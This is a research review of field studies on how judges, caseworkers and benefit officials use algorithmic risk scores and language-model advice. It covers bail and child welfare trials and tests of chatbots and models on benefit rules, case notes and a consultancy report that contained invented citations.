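Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reduced this second difficulty by studying bail decisions in which the law let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. To address selective labels, they used the random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

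Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000. Random assignment makes the two groups alike. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and hypothetically jail the 200 with the highest risk scores, which leaves 700 free, as many as the strict judge released. If 70 of them miss court or commit a crime, compared with 100 of the strict judge's 700, selecting by risk score worked better than the strict judge's decisions. The researchers don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved, because everyone they count was actually released.

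This comparison cannot cover the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. For such defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues tried different assumptions about how much judges had relied on facts that were not available to the algorithm.

In one simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm could do either while also reducing racial disparities.

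Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, probably because it applied their usual practice consistently and ignored whatever had distracted them in a particular case.

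Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm's decisions where judges made these mistakes gave better results, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs jailing against crime. The large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found therefore support correcting certain decisions more strongly than they support removing judges.

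### A deployed tool that was harsher than judges

The comparison came out differently for the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use and which is simpler than the model Kleinberg and colleagues built for their research. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, using nine factors that cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail, which a defendant must deposit before release, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

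The tool never decided a case alone, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if it had. In 943 cases, judges decided without seeing its recommendation:

- Where the judge and the tool both chose cash bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so these cases do not affect the comparison.
- Where the judge chose a signature bond, the court later saw how the defendant behaved.
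- In the other 89 cases, the judge required cash bail although the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved without bail.

The information is therefore missing for fewer than one case in ten. The researchers calculated the range of possible results for these cases, from all the defendants misbehaving to none, and used data from the rest of the trial to narrow it.

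Across that range, the tool would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. It would also have made more errors overall when the outcome measured was new violent crime. The tool and the judges generally did not differ clearly in how often they would have given a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved.

Whether the judges did better than the tool also depends on how bad one considers each mistake. For missed hearings, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing that bail could have prevented. For violent crime, the judges were preferable even if an unnecessary demand for bail counts as only about a third as bad as the crime. The tool was not clearly preferable at any of the ratios the researchers tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

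These results do not show that the tool's scores rank defendants worse than judges do. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same rate of jailing, but in Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of the 943 cases and judges required it in 25 per cent. Some of the tool's unnecessary recommendations of cash bail may come from the formula, which reflects a county's resources and tolerance of risk and which the county could change while keeping the scores.

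Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 too was harsher than the judges and made more errors overall. The test used a single prompt and an old model, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

### What changed when judges saw the recommendation

The Dane County trial mainly tested whether judges make better decisions with the tool. In each of its 1,891 cases, random assignment determined whether the judge received the tool's scores and recommendation.

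Random assignment also lets researchers compare errors without knowing how defendants who had to post bail would have behaved. For example, in each of two randomly formed groups of 1,000 defendants, about the same unknown number, N, would behave well on a signature bond. If judges without the tool give signature bonds to 600 of these people and judges with it give them to 620, then N − 600 people face bail unnecessarily in the first group and N − 620 in the second. The second group therefore has about 20 fewer of these errors, whatever the value of N.

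In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, with fairly precise estimates. The table, calculated from their reported case counts, shows how the recommendation affected decisions.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
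| Judge agreed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge agreed when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Judges chose the same option as the tool in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation, so most of their agreement with it was not deference. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5 per cent in the trial's own figures, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this higher rate as 70 per cent. The recommendation mainly changed which defendants had to post bail and barely changed how many did. It did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

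The judges overrode almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail. If they had been good at spotting its mistakes, seeing its advice should have reduced the number of unnecessary demands for bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the tool recommended bail and found no sign of such a reduction.

The researchers also tried to work out when a court should show judges the tool. The best rule they found would provide it only for defendants with a violence warning and relatively high scores for missed hearings and new crime. That rule would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

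The analysis used interim data from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so the final results may differ. The same judges decided cases with and without the tool. If they applied anything they learned from its recommendations to the cases decided without it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

Older studies suggest larger effects but are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. This would lower a detention rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many such studies compare a court before and after it adopted a tool, and courts often change other practices at the same time.

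### Judges who improve on the algorithm

Some judges may use a tool well even when the average judge does not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied individual bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

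A judge may override the algorithm because she tolerates more or less risk than its designers, or because she disagrees about how risky a defendant is. Only the second reason involves a prediction that can be right or wrong. The researchers separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they asked how many would have misbehaved had she released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but agrees with its ranking would match this figure exactly.

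The figure is hard to calculate because she has jailed some of those low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimated it in three steps:

1. They took all defendants below a given score and compared judges who released different shares of them. Suppose one judge releases 85 per cent of this group and 14 per cent of those released misbehave, while another releases 95 per cent and 15 per cent misbehave. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 15.5 per cent.
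2. They repeated this for many different scores, so that they had an estimate to match each judge's release rate.
3. They compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the matching estimate, allowing for chance. If 18 per cent of the people released by the judge in the example misbehave, her overrides have raised misconduct by 2.5 percentage points.

The comparison works because the court assigned cases almost at random. It also relies on the line continuing the same way beyond the most lenient judge, but the researchers got similar results when they extended it in other ways.

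On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent could have achieved a lower misconduct rate by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience to the others, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

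The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that both the judges and the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so the extra information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than their model, as the judges studied by Kleinberg and colleagues had.

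The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating factors, which are better predictors. They were also more easily influenced by unrelated cases. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

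These explanations are tentative because the better group has only about six judges, out of the 62 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report were in the study. The main result is more secure, and it makes any rule about human review harder to design. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would probably reduce misconduct on average, but it would also stop the best judges from correcting it. To decide which judges to trust with overrides, a court would have to measure each judge's results, which takes many cases and a method for dealing with selective labels.

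The city's algorithm did better than most judges, but the tool in Dane County looked worse than the judges there. This may be partly because Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm's ranking at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as given. The tools and the judges also differed, so either result might not hold in another court.

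### Recommendations that protect the judge

A recommendation can affect judges even if it tells them nothing new about a defendant. Albright (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using a change in Kentucky's law. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge about each arrested person and could mention whether a checklist rated the risk as low, moderate or high. The new law kept the checklist but recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still demand it if they gave a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

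The legislature's threshold was much more lenient than existing practice. About 90 per cent of cases counted as low or moderate risk, but judges had released only 32 per cent of all defendants without money bail. The checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and the recommendation applied below 14. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the threshold at 4.

After the change, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, to whom the recommendation did not apply. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

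To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 with those who scored 14 or just above. After the reform, the lower-scoring group was 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of this gap came from other differences, since judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for this group, and fewer of its members had a previous felony conviction. Those differences had existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

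The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that they had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. If R is the effect of the recommendation and L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

R = 0.062 − 0.20 × L.

The data put L between 0 and 0.081, so R is between about 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

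Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for judges. In a simplified version of her model, a judge demands money bail if

(chance of detention) × (cost to her of detaining someone) < (chance of misconduct) × (cost to her of being blamed for it).

If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can now point out that she followed the law's recommendation. This makes blame less damaging to her, so she demands bail less often even though her estimate of the risk has not changed. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, they should have had little effect on these defendants, who were obviously low risk.

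That result makes it unlikely that judges were simply learning about risk, but it does not prove that they were avoiding blame. They may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier not to give a reason. Albright did not measure the judges' motives, but she reports cases that fit her explanation, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

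The study measured how lenient judges were, not whether they made fewer mistakes. It also complicates Elish's argument about moral crumple zones, because a recommendation to release may have given judges some protection from blame. A judge who released someone despite a recommendation to detain could be more exposed to blame if that person committed a crime.

### How the influence of a tool changes over time

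Since 2003, a risk tool in Virginia has identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the tool's influence on sentences declined over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Many critics expect the opposite, that officials will defer more as they get used to a tool. The finding is evidence against growing automation bias among these judges, but it also means that a short trial may overstate a tool's lasting effect.

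Age, employment and marital status were associated with judges giving more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while black offenders received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac also used a simulation to estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people, fewer offenders would have gone to prison and reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score, so its results are less reliable than those from the methods that use random assignment.

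### How far the findings apply outside these courts

The strongest studies cover a few tools in a few places, almost all in the United States. Most of these tools are short checklists that produce a number and a one-line recommendation. A system that writes a detailed, well-argued assessment might persuade judges more, or give them more to disagree with.

Judges also differ from most officials. They usually hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and nobody can discipline them for departing from a score as a manager might discipline a caseworker. Even if judges override a tool in half of the cases where it recommends detention, staff in a benefits office might not feel free to do the same.

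## Field studies of caseworkers who receive risk scores

Most of the field evidence about caseworkers comes from American child welfare agencies, where staff read reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate the family. They often have only a few minutes, a caller's account and the family's records.

### What workers said about the scores in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, randomly gave some of its screening teams a risk score and withheld it from others. The model behind the score uses 460 facts from child welfare and benefits records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35 per cent chance. The model does not use the new report, which the team reads separately.

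*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with the risk score and some without. Teams with access to the score opened it only after they had reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a preliminary view.

Workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. When a score agreed with their view, they noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range were little help to workers deciding whether to investigate. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also displayed the chance of removal at each score, which a team could have used to set a threshold, but workers discussed only the score.

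When a score contradicted their view, workers usually discounted the score, arguing that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or to a single factor such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked details they knew. One team decided not to send an investigator to a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the old concerns.

Some of these arguments were sound, since the model did not use the new report. Others were guesses, because workers did not know how the model weighted its data. Some assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model did not use them. Workers also looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with. This is a form of selective adherence, though it came from their view of the case rather than from a stereotype. The researchers did not follow the children afterwards, so they could not tell from the transcripts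 how often the workers were right.

A high score changed a decision only twice. In one case, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. After seeing a score of 20, a worker contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation.

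Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but the sample is too small to rule one out. Their estimate is compatible with a family that scores ten points higher having about 1.8 times the odds of being investigated. The county had also just introduced the tool, and the workers may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were recording them.

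### Trials that measured decisions and outcomes

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported the results of the wider Douglas County trial in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The teams may have worried more about missing abuse than about investigating a family needlessly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) also reported in a research summary that the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5 per cent, and that staff relied on it less when they had better information from other sources.

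A larger trial in Larimer County, also in Colorado, measured what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children whose families were randomly assigned to have a score available or not. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. In Douglas County, the assignment applied to a team on a given day, so the same family could have a score one month and none the next, which makes lasting effects on a child harder to measure.

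Teams of about six people in Larimer County could consult the score but did not have to, and they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. They already had access to nearly all the information behind it. Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records, which avoids the problem of selective labels because the records exist whether or not the agency investigated a family.

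Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 0.06, or 29 per cent, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19, which better screening should not affect, did not change. The trial belonged to a research programme led partly by the tool's main developer, but Grimon and Mills had registered their main outcomes in advance. They decided later to focus the hospital analysis on children reported in the first year, but the full sample gave similar results.

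Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, but not by investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. Among the families they investigated, the share of children with injuries rose by five percentage points from 6 per cent. The children they screened out later suffered somewhat less harm, though this result is only marginally significant. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score focused more on the new allegation and on which adult had custody. The score may have summarised the family's history well enough that they could concentrate on the rest of the case.

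If this explanation is right, counting how often staff follow a tool can miss its main effect. An auditor who compared investigation rates for high-scoring families in Larimer County would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Grimon and Mills also estimated how well the algorithm could have done alone, although it never decided a case. In their January 2025 version, they found that workers with the tool did at least as well as the algorithm alone, but the estimates were imprecise. In an August 2025 revision, they claimed more firmly that the workers outperformed it.

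In Northampton County, supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a trial there covering 4,752 referrals. Giving supervisors access to a risk score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Some of that reduction may reflect the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that someone might report. The reduction also doesn't show that every additional placement was necessary.

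### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County introduced its scoring tool in August 2016. A software fault sometimes made the tool read facts in a family's records as zero, so staff handling real cases saw wrong scores. Using data on 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions.

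The researchers first checked that workers used the tool at all. The share of all referrals that were investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among referrals whose correct score for the risk of removal was at least 18. When the displayed score reached that level, the software marked the referral as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

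| Referrals after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Those marked as mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. They sent families who should have been marked mandatory for investigation about equally often, whatever score appeared on the screen. The investigators who visited the families confirmed many of these choices. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

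Scores that were too high caused more trouble than scores that were too low. Workers investigated 57 per cent of the families wrongly marked as mandatory, but some of those families may have warranted an investigation anyway, so the figure does not show how many investigations the fault caused. Below the highest range of scores, workers showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

The workers could make these corrections without noticing the fault. They had the caller's account and could open the original records, which were accurate, so they could reach the right answer by giving the score little weight. The participants in Zurich, who missed a model's largest errors, had no separate source of information. The Allegheny result is less certain than a trial's would be, because the fault did not occur at random and most displayed scores were close to the correct ones.

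### Effects on racial disparities

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, workers investigated Black children more often than White children with similar scores. The county's Department of Human Services cites research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared the change in this gap with the change among referrals that the tool did not affect. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county has reason to read research on its own tool favourably. The earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities.

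The gap can also narrow when investigations increase for both Black and White children, but more for White children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight narrowing of this kind among referrals that warranted the mandatory mark. This narrowing did not spare any Black family an investigation.

In Larimer County, the gap narrowed because workers investigated fewer Black children. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when workers didn't have the tool, and the rates were similar when they did. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers prevented disparities that the algorithm alone would have created for Hispanic and low-income children.

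*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used interviews in which caseworkers looked back on how they had used scores to deal with racial disparities, according to Eiermann and colleagues. Such interviews can reveal workers' reasons, but people may remember their decisions as fairer than they were. Albright found that Kentucky judges' overrides made disparities worse, so discretion does not reliably help or harm one group.

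### Overrides when places are scarce

The shortage of housing gives caseworkers who assign it another reason to limit their overrides. A rule may put the most vulnerable household first even when another would benefit more. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override such a rule only a limited number of times.

Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. In half of all decisions an override would achieve nothing, and in the other half it would bring an average gain of 10 on some scale of welfare. Saving the override is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and she should use it now only if the present gain is at least 5. With t decisions and k overrides left, the general rule is to override if

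gain now ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1),

where V is the most welfare she can expect from the remaining decisions. Doubling every possible gain doubles both sides, so it does not change how often she overrides. The spread of the gains does matter. If a few households would benefit enormously, she should wait for them, but if the gains are all similar, she should use her overrides early.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis, where caseworkers place homeless households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers overrode the usual rule in favour of one of these options more often when people had recently moved out of it, and less often when it was full. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past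 assignments, so some apparent overrides may be errors in that inference.

A low override rate may therefore mean that the housing is full rather than that caseworkers defer to the rule. The study does not establish that the overrides helped anyone. Its model assumes that caseworkers can see who would benefit most, but most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues had no comparable ability to improve on the algorithm.

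The priority list can also create disparities that no caseworker causes. Moon and Guha show that the size of these disparities depends on how many housing places are available. Suppose 200 people need housing, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Forty people from A and 10 from B are high priority, everyone else is low priority, and people within a category have equal chances. If there are 50 places, 40 people from A and 10 from B get housing. If there are 125, an average of 70 people from A and 55 from B do.

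| Places | Group A housed | Group B housed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 1.3 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 4 |
| 25 | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 4 |

The gap between the groups is the same with 25 places as with 125, but with 25, someone from group A is four times as likely to get housing as someone from the other group. A caseworker can move one household up the list only by moving another down, so overrides cannot make up for the shortage of places.

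### Working conditions that made disagreement possible

The teams in Colorado worked in conditions that favoured independent judgment. They discussed each family as a group and heard the new allegation before anyone opened the score. In Douglas County, teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report and up to 40 on a difficult one. In Larimer County, managers did not monitor whether staff used the tool, and staff faced no consequences for ignoring it.

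Disagreeing with the tool took more effort in Allegheny County because it required a supervisor's approval. Workers there still rejected many mandatory marks, but the extra effort seems to have mattered to some of them. The county's Department of Human Services reports that, in interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, some staff felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. These staff also did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Even in Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score.

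No study varied these conditions deliberately, so it is unclear which mattered most. The tools in the two Colorado counties and Allegheny County also share a design, and all three give staff little more than a number. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning some teams to write a reason for each override, or to see the score before the discussion.

Experience may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would catch the same errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had made decisions without the tool. The newer workers were not necessarily deferring to the scores, since their own assessments of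 risk may have been similar to the model's. But child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so an agency that relies on workers to catch a tool's mistakes may need to teach new recruits to assess a family without it.

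## Tests of language models in government analysis

A policy paper is hard to check, because any paragraph may contain a wrong fact, leave out an important one or favour one side. Researchers have therefore mostly tested language models on smaller tasks that experts can mark, such as answering a question about benefit rules or finding the relevant notes in a family's file.

Many of the models in these tests are older than the ones officials can now buy, so the measured error rates may soon be out of date. Findings about how people respond to a model's mistakes may last longer.

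### Answering questions about food benefits

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, an American benefit for people on low incomes. The caseworkers were from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply, so they did not decide claims. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors find in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

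A control group of 31 caseworkers answered questions unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had written the suggestions in advance. The researchers chose a correct or incorrect suggestion for each question, which let them set the chatbot's overall accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent. The results, from mid-2025, therefore depend less on how good GPT-4o was than on how people respond to right and wrong advice.

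Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions averaged 70 per cent. The gain was 8 percentage points with the least accurate chatbots (whose suggestions were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time) and 27 points with the most accurate (96 per cent or more).

The next table shows how often caseworkers chose the right answer to the 35 questions for which the models had produced a plausible wrong one.

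| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong advice did most damage on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability p, and people respond to its suggestions as they did in the trial. On easy questions their expected accuracy is

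0.854p + 0.297(1 − p),

which exceeds the unaided 75 per cent only if p is above about 0.81. On hard questions the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.17, because unaided caseworkers did no better than someone guessing. The threshold for easy questions is rough, since it comes from only four of them. Still, an office would probably gain most from a chatbot on unfamiliar rules, and could lose accuracy by showing its answers to staff who already know them.

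The caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They also rejected a lot of good advice. With the most accurate chatbots they scored 76 per cent, but they would have scored at least 96 per cent by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues consider the rejection of good advice the larger problem as chatbots improve.

The researchers had asked people not to look anything up, so participants, like those in Zurich, had no other evidence to check the advice against. A caseworker at work could open the policy manual. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the relevant rule word for word, which would make checking quicker, though staff would still need time for it. In the trial, people took about as long per question with the chatbot's suggestions (about 37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

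Multiple-choice tests may also overstate a chatbot's accuracy. A chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers like these answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers asked it to answer 89 of the questions in its own words, its accuracy fell to 76 per cent.

### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

Colorado's labour department tested a system that drafts questions for officials to edit. When someone claims unemployment benefit after resigning, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker or the former employer for more detail. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, trained LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta, to suggest topics for these questions and draft them. They chose a model the department could run on its own secure system, because claimants' records had to stay on it. Other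 agencies with sensitive files may face the same restriction, so tests of the most powerful commercial models may not apply to them.

Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 drafts. Members of the department's quality assurance team then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. Drafts written with it averaged 4.3 questions, compared with 3.8 without it, and reviewers did not clearly prefer them (p = 0.37). For simple claims, adjudicators could use the tool to confirm quickly that they had little left to ask. For complicated ones, they spent the time they had saved on editing.

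The tool looked much better when reviewers compared its work with the questions the department had actually sent when it first handled the claims.

| Draft compared with the department's original questions | Reviewers preferred the draft | Reviewers preferred the original |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model alone | 54% | 31% |
| Written by trial adjudicators without the model | 56% | 26% |

Adjudicators without the model did just as well against the old questions as those with it. They may have been more skilled than average, had less pressure from waiting claims, or taken more care because they knew they were in a trial. From the first row alone, the department might have credited the model with a large improvement. That row also comes from only 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.1).

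The tool may help some staff more than others. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', so the tool seemed to bring them up to their colleagues' level. Two people are too few to establish this, but it fits the food benefits trial, in which correct advice helped most where people knew least.

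The claims were old, so nobody answered the new questions, and the trial could not show whether the tool would make benefits decisions more accurate.

### What a model misses in a long file

A language model can read far more text than an official has time to read. A Canadian child welfare agency had 52,748 routine case notes on 720 families, and its managers wanted to know why some cases lasted so long. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, could find the notes that showed a family working towards the goals in its plan. A researcher also read and labelled by hand all 6,031 notes on 100 of the families.

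| Length of case | Model agreed with the researcher | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance,

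κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

For the shortest cases, the figures imply that two labellers who ignored the content would have agreed about half the time. Agreement of 80 per cent therefore gives a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The model did worst on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. In these cases, new problems often made the plan outdated. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer visit a child as planned. The model tended to mark notes about such problems as relevant to the old goals.

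Many of the missed notes contained terms that a caseworker would recognise. One family's goal was for someone to use mental health services, and a note recorded that a hospital, identified only by its initials, had admitted the person under a "Form 1". The model did not connect the note with the goal. A glossary, a better prompt or a larger model might prevent this error.

Omissions, such as benefit claims that a model fails to flag, are harder to notice than false alarms. A summary may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a fact that would change a minister's mind. Someone has to read at least a sample of the original material to find what is missing.

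Some disagreements had no correct answer. One plan required the agency to refer separated parents to a mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. Moon and colleagues had to discuss whether this counted as progress on the goal. The agency's staff could see why a manager might say no and a caseworker might say yes. A better model would not settle that question, because the agency has to decide what it means by progress.

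### Invented sources

A model can also cite sources that do not exist. It generates a reference from patterns in its training data, so it can attach a plausible title to a real academic's name.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. Deloitte's report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. He told Associated Press (2025) that he had found up to 20 errors. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment.

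The department learned of the problem from a journalist. Its released correspondence also describes a subtler error, in which the report cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under a false title to support a principle of software design. According to the journalist's email, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone who checked only that Carney had published in the cited journal might have missed the error.

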